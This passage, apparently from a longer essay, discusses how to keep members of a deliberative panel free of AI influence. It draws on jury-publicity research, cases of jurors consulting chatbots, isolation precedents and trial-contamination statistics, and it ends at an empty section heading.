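Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher, thinks the effect of pretrial publicity is "massively overstated". In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he points out that real trials often start between six months and two years after the defendant is first brought to court, while experiments usually wait only weeks. He cites a 2002 study in which people read three front-page stories about a notorious murderer, whose name appeared 17 times. Two weeks later, only one of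 them could recall the name. Bruschke also argues that a trial focuses jurors' attention on the evidence so intensely that earlier news matters little. He says no single flaw in the experiments is serious, but they all make the effect look larger.

His own studies use court records. In a 1999 study of all federal murder trials over three years, the conviction rate was the same for cases with heavy publicity and cases with none, and highest for cases with a little. Convicted defendants received longer sentences if their cases had more publicity. He found similar results in murder and bank robbery cases in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Detroit. A 2016 study found an effect from positive publicity but none from negative. He accepts that the evidence as a whole is equivocal.

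The objection about delay is a good one, but jurors could forget a murderer's name and still remember that he seemed guilty. Two theories explain how an early impression could remain after jurors forget the facts behind it. According to the story model, jurors fit the evidence into a story they have already begun to build, and ignore or misread whatever doesn't fit. According to predecisional distortion theory, they start to favour one side and then give too much weight to evidence that supports it. In both theories, early news changes how jurors understand the trial, so it can affect their votes even if they no longer remember it.

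Steblay and her colleagues also found larger effects in studies with longer gaps between the publicity and the verdict, the opposite of what Bruschke's argument implies. This comparison is weak because studies with long gaps probably differed from the others in other ways. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) investigated more directly whether the effects last and whether laboratory findings apply to real settings. According to its summary, the results answer some of the courts' doubts on both points.

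Court records can hide the effect of publicity on jurors. Publicity may attract better defence lawyers, as Bruschke acknowledges, and judges may question jurors more carefully in a famous case. These precautions could offset any hostility that publicity creates, leaving conviction rates equal. So his results are good evidence that famous defendants don't always do worse, but weaker evidence about what happens when an exposed person joins a group and nobody takes precautions.

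### Ruva and Coy's mixed juries

Courts often assume that jurors correct one another's biases by talking. Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy of the University of South Florida tested this in an experiment published in 2020, which Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarises. They divided 495 students into 96 juries of four to six people.

Each student read one of three sets of material: coverage hostile to the defendant, coverage hostile to the prosecution, or irrelevant crime stories. A week later they watched a 21-minute edited video of a real trial. The defendant was a woman accused of killing a nine-month-old boy in her care, who she said had injured his head by falling off a couch. The coverage hostile to the prosecution focused on the boy's parents. After the video, each student gave a verdict, deliberated with a jury for 25 minutes, and then gave an individual verdict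 again.

Three of the six types of jury were "pure", meaning that every member had read the same kind of material. The other three were "mixed", with about half the members from one reading group and half from another. If the types were equally common, there were about 16 juries of each, so a comparison between whole juries might detect only large differences.

Before deliberating, students who had read coverage hostile to the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read coverage hostile to the prosecution were the least likely. The effect of deliberation depended on the coverage and on who else was on the jury.

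| What students had read | On a pure jury | On a mixed jury |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage hostile to the prosecution | Less likely to vote guilty than before deliberating, and rated the parents as less credible than their counterparts on mixed juries did | Less biased than their counterparts on pure juries |
| Coverage hostile to the defendant | Less likely to vote guilty than before, but with more biased ratings of the defendant's and parents' credibility | Less likely to vote guilty than before |
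| Irrelevant crime stories | Less likely to vote guilty than before | Less likely to vote guilty than before, with signs of bias passed on by jurors who had read coverage hostile to the prosecution |

Bias spread from exposed to unexposed jurors, but only when the coverage was hostile to the prosecution. Ruva and Coy suggest that this coverage offered another explanation of the boy's death, that his parents were responsible and the wrong person was on trial. Exposed jurors could tell that story to the others, who had no competing story.

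The influence of coverage hostile to the defendant didn't spread in the same way, and after deliberation the verdicts of people who had read it no longer differed significantly from those of people who had read irrelevant stories. The researchers attribute this to a leniency shift. During deliberation, jurors remind each other that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which moves votes towards not guilty. This shift could also have hidden some spread of the hostile coverage's influence, because it would have pushed unexposed jurors in the opposite direction.

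Only the pure juries that had read coverage hostile to the prosecution showed a clear bias in their group verdicts. In four of the six types of jury, between two and four juries failed to agree, probably because 25 minutes was too short. The participants were students with an average age of 21, and most were women. Despite these limits, the experiment is a good reason not to count on discussion to remove outside influence.

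### A few heavy AI users in a group

A few heavy AI users could influence the rest of a panel that works without AI, as the exposed jurors influenced the unexposed ones. But heavy users would usually make up a smaller share of a small group on a panel than exposed jurors did in Ruva and Coy's mixed juries, where about half the members had read the same material. If 24 of 100 members use AI every day, as in a representative American panel, and organisers form groups of ten at random, only about 6% of groups will contain five or more daily users. Most will have one, two or three.

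A lone member is less able to change opinions than half a jury. Groups tend to move towards what most of their members already think, which is how Ruva and Coy explain the stronger bias on some pure juries. If one daily AI user has become more favourable to asteroid mining and the other nine people in her group have not, she is more likely to move towards their view than they are towards hers.

An argument could still spread from one person. Suppose a member has learned from a chatbot that a fifty-year wait would mainly benefit countries that already have rockets, because they would use the time to prepare. If the argument is new to the rest of the group, they may adopt it, much as the unexposed jurors seem to have adopted the story about the parents. The argument could be sound, but it would have come from AI, and the organisers might mistake it for the group's own reasoning.

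A panel also has no equivalent of the leniency shift. Jurors start from a presumption of innocence, which gives them a reason to resist hostile coverage. Members of a panel on space claims start with no presumption in favour of either waiting or allowing claims, so if AI has moved some of them one way, they have no shared rule that would counteract it.

The pure juries may be more relevant to AI-free panels than the mixed ones. If most panel members have absorbed the same framing from search summaries, news and chatbots, they may agree from the start and become more certain through discussion. Removing the few heaviest users would do little about this. However, votes on pure juries became more biased for only one of the two kinds of coverage. Panel members are also unlikely to have been influenced as uniformly as students who all read the same stories.

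Researchers could directly test how the number of chatbot users in a group affects the other members. In each group of ten, they could ask zero, one, three or five members to discuss a question with a chatbot a week beforehand. With four weekends instead of 25 minutes, members would have more time to correct a bad argument, but also to repeat it to people in other groups.

### Jurors who ask a chatbot

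In June 2026 a murder trial in Georgia stopped during jury selection. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others. The judge held that person in contempt of court, dismissed all the other prospective jurors and rescheduled the trial for November.

The court therefore lost the whole group over one person's question. The court clerk could report it to the judge because the juror had talked. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question and kept the answer to herself could have joined the jury without anyone knowing. The judge didn't have to work out how far the information had spread or whether it had changed anyone's opinion, because he could start again with new people.

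Courts have a limited number of replacement jurors once a trial is under way. The Signal's *Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case* (2026) describes a month-long murder trial in California that ended in a mistrial in November 2026 because of a juror's use of social media. The court had already excused two jurors, and a prosecutor said they "ran out of jurors". A juror who spoke anonymously said some of the others had used their phones during deliberations because they no longer wanted to take part. The case shows that jurors may use their phones even when they are supposed to be deliberating, although AI did not cause this mistrial.

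Known cases are probably a poor guide to how often jurors consult chatbots. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) says that, as of June 2026, nobody had reported a civil verdict being overturned because of a juror's AI use, and suggests that such use has probably gone undetected. To overturn a verdict, a court has to establish that misconduct took place and then decide whether it affected the outcome. With AI, the court has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what she asked and what it answered. A saved chat history could make this easier than reconstructing a conversation with a neighbour, but only if the juror hands it over or the court can obtain it.

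The same article argues that a chatbot is a greater threat to a trial than an ordinary web search. A juror who finds a definition of negligence on Wikipedia probably recognises it as informal. A chatbot may give her a confident, legal-sounding definition that applies in a different state or cites a case that doesn't exist. The argument is plausible, but the article includes no experiment comparing the two, and its advice is aimed at defence lawyers. It recommends asking prospective jurors about their AI use and requesting instructions that mention AI by name.

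### Rules that mention AI, and rules that don't

New Mexico has adopted such an instruction for civil trials. A committee proposed it on 6 March 2025, and nobody submitted a comment, according to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025). The court approved it on 31 October 2025, and it applies to cases pending or filed on or after 31 December. Under the final wording in the court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025), jurors may not use electronic devices to research any issue in the trial, and this "includes the use of artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT". The ban applies at all hours until the jurors return their verdict and the judge discharges them.

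The instruction doesn't define AI, but that matters less than it would for a general "no AI" rule, because the ban depends on what jurors use AI for. A juror can presumably still use ChatGPT to plan a holiday, but she can't look up the case and read the AI summary above the search results, because the instruction also bars using search engines to research the trial.

Committees in the federal circuits, the regions into which the US appeals courts are divided, publish model jury instructions that trial judges can adapt. Several current sets don't mention AI, including the Third Circuit's civil instructions, the Sixth Circuit's *Deliberations and Verdict* (2026) for criminal trials, and the Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury* for civil trials.

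| Instructions | Date | Some of the products they list | Mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, civil | In force since December 2025 | Google, Wikipedia, ChatGPT, Facebook | Yes |
| Judicial Conference | Updated June 2020 | Facebook, WhatsApp, Snapchat | No |
| Ninth Circuit, civil | Revised March 2025 | X, TikTok, Instagram | No |
| Third Circuit, civil | Updated March 2026 | BlackBerry, iPhone, MySpace, YouTube | No |
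| Sixth Circuit, criminal | Current to May 2026 | BlackBerry, MySpace, WhatsApp | No |

Jurors in these courts still may not ask a chatbot about the case. All four sets ban research, and the Third Circuit's wording also covers any electronic tool that jurors might use "to help you decide the case". The Sixth Circuit's wording is slightly less clear, because it bars jurors from researching the case or communicating about it to anyone. A juror who asks a chatbot to organise her own notes might think that she is neither doing research nor communicating with a person.

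The published texts may also differ from what jurors hear. The Third Circuit's committee tells judges to insert current examples as technologies change, so a judge could add ChatGPT without waiting for a revision. Naming ChatGPT seems sensible because some people don't think of asking a chatbot as research, but there is little evidence so far on whether naming it makes jurors less likely to use it.

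### Impartiality and ignorance

Courts' methods depend on publicity being about a particular case. A judge can name the defendant and ask who has read about her, and most people will know whether they have. Organisers of a panel can ask who has discussed asteroids with a chatbot, but that will miss someone whose ideas about property and risk have changed through two years of conversations on other subjects. If she hasn't noticed the change, questioning won't reveal it.

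Postponing or moving a trial also helps courts more than similar steps would help the organisers of an AI-free panel. News coverage of a crime usually dies down, so a delay gives jurors time to forget it. Potential panel members would keep using AI and reading text written with it during a delay. A court can move a trial to a town where few people have heard of the defendant, but hardly any places remain where people encounter no AI. Organisers who recruited in a country with fewer AI users would get the views of a different public from the one they meant to ask. Sequestration would prevent most new exposure, but it can't remove what jurors or panel members absorbed before they arrived.

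In jury research, the closest match to ambient exposure is general publicity, which is coverage of a type of crime or a social issue rather than of the case itself. In *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions*, Kovera (2002) examined how the influence of this publicity depends on jurors' gender and attitudes and on the slant of the coverage. Steblay and her colleagues found weaker effects for general publicity than for coverage of the specific case. By analogy, an AI-written article about property rights might affect a panel on asteroids less than an AI-written article about asteroids would. But experiments like these expose people to limited material, so they can't show what years of exposure would do.

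In court, a defence lawyer who suspects that a juror has researched the case also has a strong reason to prove it, and a judge can punish jurors who disobey. A panel usually has no one with that motive or that power. If its members were exposed to AI long before they volunteered, replacements drawn from the public would have had much the same exposure.

The most important difference between courts and AI-free panels is what they require. Courts ask jurors to be impartial, which doesn't mean knowing nothing. New Mexico instructs jurors that they "need not ignore" their backgrounds, including their education and work. The commentary on that instruction quotes a ruling that jurors may draw on what they have learned from everyday life, and everyday life includes AI for a growing number of jurors.

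At the 2026 arson trial of a man accused of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors presented his ChatGPT conversations as evidence. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the jury split ten to two in favour of the defence and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said afterwards that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time. She hadn't broken any rule by bringing that experience to the jury, and it may have helped her understand why somebody would use a chatbot as a diary.

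Courts sometimes ask jurors to set aside something they know. Under the Third Circuit's instructions, jurors who understand a witness's foreign language must rely on the official translation, so that everyone considers the same evidence. A juror can do this because she knows which words she would have translated differently. A panel member told to disregard AI's influence would have nothing definite to set aside, because she can't identify the opinions she would have held without AI.

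## An isolation protocol, step by step

Once organisers have chosen the members, they can limit further AI influence on them with an isolation protocol, a set of rules that controls members' devices, contacts and reading for a fixed time. In the lightest version, members pledge to avoid AI. A stricter version adds supervision during the sessions but lets members go home afterwards. In the strictest, members live on site until they have voted.

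In the space example, the four weekends span 23 days, from the first Saturday to the last Sunday. If members also give up AI for two weeks beforehand, they will go without it for 37 days. Judging by the earlier washout estimates, two weeks is too short to clear most shifts in opinion. But it might interrupt some habits, and many chatbot users can manage it.

### What happens when people give up technology

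In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All normally used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had said they would stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, so it could also detect ChatGPT use on a phone.

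Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group. But only 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, and the most likely reason is money. Both groups could earn $22.25 for completing surveys, but the two-week group could earn another $80 by complying, while the one-day group could earn only another $5.71. Of everyone assigned to two weeks, 70% both finished and complied fully.

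Even 70% may be optimistic for a panel. The researchers screened 7,900 people to find 1,250 who qualified, partly because participants had to accept the $40. Someone who used another chatbot on her phone would also have counted as compliant unless she admitted it.

A broader ban had much lower compliance. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a laptop or tablet, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025). Only 57% installed the app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. People who kept the block for at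 least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before the study began, according to a summary by Pamela Ferdinand. A panel that kept only its compliant members might therefore lose its more distractible ones.

Neither trial was about politics. The best evidence on opinions comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They became less politically polarised but also knew less about the news. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. The researchers had first asked 2,743 users how much they would want to be paid to leave, so the experiment, like the ChatGPT one, covered people willing to stop for payment.

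A much smaller study shows more clearly what people miss about chatbots. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid frequent users in South Korea about $48 each to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. They recruited 11 people and excluded one who didn't follow the protocol. Participants put off tasks until the study was over and accepted lower standards in their own reading and writing. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. People could hardly postpone their work for 37 days.

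### The nine steps

| Step | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline survey and exposure record | None, but organisers learn how much AI use each panel starts with | Influence that members have forgotten or never noticed |
| 2. Two weeks without AI at home | New conversations with chatbots just before the panel | Carry-over, and chatbots on a relative's phone |
| 3. Supervised sessions or residence | AI use during meetings and, in residence, in the evenings | With day sessions, everything members do at home |
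| 4. Control of devices | Chatbots, search summaries and AI built into phones | A hidden second device |
| 5. Permitted reading | AI-written web pages and social media posts | AI-written passages in print |
| 6. Limits on family contact | Relatives who look up the panel's question with AI | A relative who brings it up anyway |
| 7. Rules for staff | AI-drafted notes, and chatbot answers passed on in conversation | What staff absorbed before they arrived |
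| 8. Reporting of breaches | Further spread of an AI answer, if someone reports it quickly | Breaches that nobody notices or admits |
| 9. Exit interview | None, but organisers hear about breaches they missed | Anything members forget or hide |

Organisers should run the baseline survey before the lottery that divides the 200 people, so that nobody's answers depend on which panel they join. Members would rate the postponement, take a short quiz on space law, and report how often they use AI and where they get their news. A second rating after the two weeks at home would show whether opinions had changed before any deliberation.

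For those two weeks, organisers could give everyone software that blocks chatbots, which mainly helps people who would otherwise open one out of habit. They should also pay everyone the same. At $40 a week, 37 days would cost about $211 a person, or $42,000 for both panels. Paying only the AI users would be cheaper, but it would give abstainers a reason to claim that they use AI too.

Payment should depend on attending and answering the surveys, not on avoiding AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants received the bonus only if they complied, which gave anyone who had used AI a reason to hide it.

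Some members will need AI for their jobs. Organisers could let them use it for tasks their employers require, provided that the members record their use and never ask it about space, politics or ethics. This exception weakens the protocol, but without it the panel would lose most of its programmers.

### Phones and hidden devices

During the sessions, members would leave their phones in lockers and use the organisers' laptops. The 2025 papal conclave started with a milder rule for its 133 cardinals. They were to leave their devices in their rooms, and the Vatican would trust them to comply without searching them, according to Ara's *Digits and Andromynas*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Vatican's spokesman at first said much the same about phones, but announced a few hours later that cardinals would have to hand them in.

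The Vatican also switched off the mobile phone signal throughout its territory and installed jammers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Absolute secrecy, on pain of excommunication*. Ordinary organisers usually can't do this, because many countries ban private jamming. Even if they could, blocking the signal would not be enough, because some AI runs on a device's own chip and needs no network, as a student points out in The Korea Times' *'How could we possibly detect them?'* (2026).

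Days before South Korea's November 2026 university entrance exam, the top scorer in a different national exam admitted cheating with a miniature camera and AI. At one school, supervisors had candidates take off their glasses and roll up their sleeves, and new guidelines called for security stickers on buttoned clothing, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘안경 벗어 책상 위로, 단추엔 보안 스티커’… AI 부정행위 차단 총력전*. The government also sent emergency alerts so that any hidden phone would sound an alarm.

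These searches were hard on the staff. Segye Ilbo's *경기 수능 감독교사 93.4% “극심한 부담·혼란”* reports that a teachers' union surveyed 332 people who had worked at exam sites, and 93.4% reported strain or confusion. Three-quarters objected to being responsible for devices too small to see. That objection is clearly fair, though the union was campaigning for better conditions, so its members may have been more likely than others to complain.

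A panel member has far less to gain from cheating than a university applicant, so lockers and a friendly reminder are probably enough. Body searches would drive away honest volunteers.

### Reading, family and staff

*Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), the Vatican's constitution for papal elections, bars cardinals in a conclave from receiving newspapers, listening to the radio or watching television. They also may not write to or telephone anyone outside unless a committee of cardinals has confirmed that the reason is grave and urgent. They have to settle their other business beforehand.

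South Korea isolates the people who write its university entrance exam for much longer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *College entrance exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* reports that in 2026 about 500 writers and reviewers and 280 administrative staff spent some 40 days at a secret location without phones or tablets. They could use the internet only to look up reference material. JoongAng Ilbo's *수능 출제위원들 역대 최장 41일 ‘감금생활’… 마지막 시험 시작 후 집으로* reports that guards watched such searches in an earlier year.

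News still reached the writing team. At a briefing on exam day, the team's head said its members knew well that problems with AI had unsettled the country while they worked, according to HeadTopics' *2027학년도 수능 영어 '안정적' 1등급, 사교육 배제된 공교육 중심 출제*.

AI can also influence the exam through print. The writers check 400 to 500 commercial workbooks, some of them published during the isolation, and replace any question that looks too similar. Private cram schools use AI to generate hundreds of likely questions, so the writers make their own trickier to avoid a match, a former committee chair says in The Korea Times' *Insiders expose flaws in Korea's college entrance exam* (2026). AI can therefore affect the exam even if none of its writers opens a chatbot. (The English version of that article is itself an AI translation.)

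Checking for overlap can also leave less time for other reviews. The former head of the exam institute said staff failed to review the difficulty of the 2025 English paper properly because they were rushing to replace questions.

A panel on space claims can allow its members more reading material than a conclave does. They could read the briefing, a shelf of older books and a printed national newspaper. Detectors flag few articles in large American newspapers as AI-written, and a complete ban on news would leave members unaware of events that might matter to their decision. Organisers shouldn't cut out individual articles, since members would reasonably wonder what was missing.

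Most people care more about family contact than about newspapers. Members in residence could call home every evening from an ordinary telephone, after asking their relatives not to discuss space. Members who go home between sessions need the same rule. Without AI, they may ask other people for answers, and a husband asked who owns the Moon may well look it up with a chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, 7.7% of the two-week group's comments on their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

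Everyone who works inside a conclave, including the doctors and dining-room staff, swears an oath of secrecy, according to the BBC's *Conclave*. A panel doesn't need an oath from its cooks, but it should ask them not to discuss the topic with members. Facilitators and note-takers should follow the same AI rule as members, and authorship logs would cover anything staff write.

### Reporting breaches

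A member who has used AI should be able to tell one named person in private, without losing her seat or pay. That person would write down what she asked, what the AI answered and who she has talked to since. The organisers could then ask her not to repeat the answer and, after the vote, check whether it had spread through her group.

If a panelist keeps using AI on purpose, expelling her would change the panel's makeup and discourage others from admitting their own use. It seems better to let her stay and publish the result both with and without her vote.

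An interviewer from outside the organising team should speak to each member after the vote. She could ask whether anyone read aloud from a screen, what the member wanted to look up but couldn't, and whether living or eating with the others made it harder to disagree with them.

### Comparing the three levels

For full residence, organisers would have to change the timetable, because hardly anyone can live in a hotel for 23 days. Members could arrive on a Friday evening, meet for eight days in a row and leave after voting on the second Saturday. Including two weeks at home beforehand, they would go without AI for 22 days.

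The ChatGPT trial provides a rough estimate of how many would break the rule. Suppose 81.4% of regular users comply for 14 days and the rest of the period goes equally well. Over 37 days, the share who comply throughout would be

0.814^(37/14) = 0.58

so 42% would use AI at least once. A representative American panel of 100 has about 49 chatbot users, 24 of whom use one daily. If only the daily users break the rule at this rate, about 10 members will do so, and if all 49 users do, about 21 will. For two weeks at home, the same calculation gives between 4 and 9.

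| | Pledge | Supervised sessions, nights at home | Full residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 37 days | 37 days | 22 days |
| Burden | Inconvenience at work and at home | The same, plus eight days without a phone during meetings | Eight nights away and five working days |
| Members who use AI at least once (estimates) | 15 to 30 | 10 to 21, nearly all at home | 4 to 9, nearly all before arrival |
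| Waking hours under supervision once meetings start (estimates) | None | 17% | Nearly all |
| Remaining exposure | Members' own devices, news, family and friends | The same, but only outside sessions | Printed material, staff and calls home |

The range for the pledge is a guess, set higher than the range for supervised sessions because members would have no blocking software and nobody checking. The 17% assumes 64 hours of meetings out of 368 waking hours. All the estimates of AI use could be too high if people slip mostly in the first few days, or too low if they hide it. They also leave out accidental use, such as reading an AI search summary.

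Supervised sessions with nights at home seem the best choice for most panels. Residence might prevent six to twelve more people from using AI, but many people couldn't come. Residence makes more sense for a decision as hard to reverse as permanent claims in space, if the organisers can afford to help people attend. A pledge alone is cheap enough for a pilot.

### Who can't come, and who needs AI

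A nurse on shifts, a farmer and a single parent would struggle to leave home for eight nights. Organisers can pay for lost wages and care, or let a parent bring a baby and a babysitter, but money won't persuade everyone. JoongAng Ilbo reported that the exam writers were paid about 300,000 won (roughly $200) a day, and that many people still turned the job down because of the stress. Paying 200 panel members that much for eight days would cost about $320,000, excluding hotels.

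Quotas can keep the right number of carers on the panel, but the carers who accept will be those with a relative who can take over or a flexible employer. Day sessions reduce this problem, though weekend workers would still have to give up shifts.

Members who rely on AI for access need a different kind of help, and a panel could supply them with approved tools. Hwang's *올해 수능 11월19일 시행…가채점표 공식 공개·EBS 연계 50% 유지* reports that South Korea's entrance exam similarly bans all electronic devices that candidates bring, but gives those with severe visual impairments a braille paper, a talking computer and up to 1.7 times the usual time.

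Members can keep using a program that reads the briefing aloud exactly as written, even if AI produces the voice, because it adds no arguments. Automatic captions are also fairly safe for a deaf member if someone corrects the errors. Members who rely on a chatbot to summarise or translate the briefing would need a human reader or interpreter instead, because the chatbot's output determines what they learn. They should also receive the text a week or two early.

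Conclaves do some of this too. A cardinal who needs a nurse can bring one, and in 2025 a sick cardinal planned to take part from his room, according to EBU Spotlight's *From Hollywood to Holy See*.

### Consent and the right to leave

Isolation precedents are a poor guide to when panelists should be allowed to leave. A cardinal who leaves a conclave can return only if he left because of illness or another grave reason. South Korea's exam writers could leave only for emergencies, such as a death in the immediate family, and then only for a few hours with an escort.

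Panel members are volunteers and must be able to leave at any time, get their phones back at once and keep the pay they have earned. Paying by the day helps, because a large sum at the end could pressure someone into staying. Relatives need a phone number that staff answer day and night. A member who leaves for a funeral should be able to come back, and the record should note that she spent a day outside.

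Organisers should explain all this before people agree to take part, and mention that the effects of abstaining may outlast the panel. Facebook users who stopped using it for four weeks used it much less afterwards. Two weeks after the ChatGPT trial, the group that had stopped for longer still reported using AI less, although the usage data some of them shared showed no clear difference.

### When members can't look things up

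Members without AI or an open internet connection will know less about some points. In the diary study by Oh and colleagues, participants who had grown used to chatbots found ordinary web searches tiresome, and some gave up looking for information. A panel member who wonders on Saturday whether anyone has ever mined an asteroid may have lost interest by the time an expert arrives on Sunday.

A research desk would help. A librarian who works without AI could answer written questions briefly, with sources, ideally within the hour. The librarian would have to choose what to include, so both panels should see every question and answer.

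Some questions will still go unanswered, and members may rely on whatever the most confident person remembers. Organisers can check for this by giving both panels the factual quiz again at the end.

### Why both panels need the same conditions

Isolation can change how people judge a question for reasons unrelated to AI. In the trials, people who gave up Facebook became less polarised, and people who cut off mobile internet paid attention better. In the ChatGPT trial, the two-week group met more people in person than the one-day group and felt slightly less lonely, by 0.1 standard deviations, though 42% of the two-week group's comments described little or no change in their social lives. These people were living at home, and eight days in a hotel with the same companions could have a larger effect.

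Isolation could help or hurt the panel's discussion of the space question. Members away from their jobs and bills might find it easier to think about people fifty years from now. They might also get tired, or avoid arguing with someone they will see at breakfast.

Suppose 40 members of each panel favour postponement at the start, discussion adds 10 votes, the AI adviser adds another 10 and isolation adds 8. If only the unassisted panel is isolated, it ends at 58 and the assisted panel at 60. The organisers see a gap of two votes and conclude that the adviser made no difference. If both panels are isolated, they end at 58 and 68, and the gap equals the adviser's 10 votes. (The example ignores chance and assumes that the effects simply add up.)

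The assisted panel should therefore follow the whole protocol, except for its use of the adviser. Its members would give up other AI for the same two weeks, hand in their phones, read the same newspaper and receive the same pay. They would use the adviser only on the organisers' laptops and only for the panel's work. During the residential stage, the two panels would stay in separate but similar buildings. Organisers could assign rooms by lottery, as the Vatican did in 2025 according to National Catholic Reporter (2025), so that friends or allies don't end up next door to each other.

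Some differences between the panels will remain. Members of the assisted panel may talk to each other less because they can ask the adviser instead. This is one of the adviser's effects, so organisers should measure it, perhaps by timing how long members talk, and not try to prevent it. Organisers also can't hide from either panel which one has the adviser. Members of the unassisted panel may resent giving up AI more than members of the assisted panel, who still have some, and more of them may drop out. Organisers should report dropout separately for each panel, with the reasons people gave.

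## How contamination distorts the comparison, and what can be corrected

Even under a strict protocol, some members of the unassisted panel will probably take in AI advice, so the organisers have to estimate how far this distorts the comparison. They can make a reasonable correction if one panel received more advice than the other and they know roughly how much each received. But if AI shifted both panels' views by the same amount before the panels met, the organisers can't detect the shift from the trial's own data.

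### How dilution shrinks the gap

Suppose 40 of 100 members would favour postponing space claims after four weekends without any AI, and an adviser raises support by 20 percentage points among the people who use it. On the assisted panel 90 members use the adviser, so support rises by 18 points to 58. On the unassisted panel 40 members quietly ask chatbots at home, and the answers influence them just as much. Support there rises by 8 points to 48. The gap between the panels is

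20 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 10 points

which is half the adviser's real effect. Trial researchers call this dilution.

A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, organisers need about 95 people on each panel. For a 10-point difference they need about 390, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed. With 100 people on each panel, they would detect the 10-point gap only about 30% of the time, and the rest of the time they would probably report that the adviser made no clear difference.

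Contamination of 40% would be high for a medical trial, though not unheard of. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 234 trials of mental health treatments. Only 23 reported what share of the control arm had received the treatment, so their figures may not be typical. The median among them was 13%, and the middle half ranged from 5% to 33%.

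Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argues that researchers can often deal with dilution by recruiting more people. On his figures, a trial in which 30% of the control arm is contaminated needs about twice the usual sample. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* disagrees, arguing that contamination biases the result and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. The two positions can be reconciled if the larger sample is used only to detect an effect, not to measure its size. With two panels of 4,000, researchers would have strong evidence that the adviser has some influence, but they would still estimate it at 10 points instead of 20. Torgerson himself warns that a diluted effect can be statistically significant and yet look too small to matter.

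### Dividing by the difference in use

The standard correction reverses the dilution. Organisers divide the gap by the difference in AI use between the panels:

10 / (0.9 − 0.4) = 20 points

Cuzick and colleagues (1997) developed a correction of this kind for medicine in *Adjusting for Noncompliance and Contamination in Randomized Clinical Trials*. Economists derived the same correction in a different way. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, refers readers to a 1996 paper by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin for the theory.

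On the unassisted panel, 40 members used AI although the rule forbade it, so about 40 in every 100 would use it whichever panel the lottery put them on. On the assisted panel, 10 members ignored the adviser, so about 10 in every 100 would never use it. Neither group contributes to the gap, because its members behave the same way on both panels. The other 50 use AI only if their panel has an adviser. The gap of 10 votes must therefore come from these 50 people, which makes it 20% of their votes.

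Dividing the gap compares only the panels that the lottery created, so it avoids a bias that could arise from comparing everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't, regardless of panel. Members who break a rule to consult a chatbot may be keener than the rest on technology, and also on mining asteroids. Comparing users with non-users would then mix the influence of AI with the outlook of the people who like it.

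The correction increases the estimate and its margin of error by about the same proportion, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. With 100 people on each panel, a gap of 10 points, give or take 14, becomes an effect of 20 points, give or take 28, which chance could still explain.

This matters most to organisers who hope to show that an adviser is harmless. Cuzick and colleagues point out that when many people take a treatment they weren't assigned, the uncorrected margin of error can be unrealistically narrow for a trial meant to show that two treatments are equivalent. If panels of 1,000 finished one point apart, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, the adviser's effect would seem to be no more than about 5 points, but after the correction it could be as much as 11.

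### What the division assumes

First, being on the assisted panel must affect members' votes only through AI. If members of the unassisted panel resent going without an adviser, and this lowers their support for postponement by 3 points, the gap will be 13 points instead of 10. The division then doubles the 3-point error to 6, making the corrected estimate 26 instead of 20.

This also requires that nobody uses AI only because of the ban. If a few contrary people do, and AI affects them differently from everyone else, the result is no longer the average effect on any identifiable group.

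Data can sometimes refute these assumptions but can never prove them. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) studies how to test them together, and a simple version of such a test works for panels. In the example, 24 members of the unassisted panel used AI and voted for postponement. They would have used AI on either panel, so the assisted panel should contain about 24 similar people, plus others whom the adviser persuaded. If only 12 members of the assisted panel used AI and voted for postponement, at least one assumption would probably be wrong.

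Even when the assumptions hold, the 20-point estimate applies only to the 50 members whose AI use depended on their panel. It leaves out the 40 who would use AI anyway, and they may be the people AI influences most. METR's experiment similarly lost the programmers keenest on AI. Angrist, in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, calls attempts to extend such an estimate to a whole population "inherently speculative".

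### Partial and unrecorded exposure

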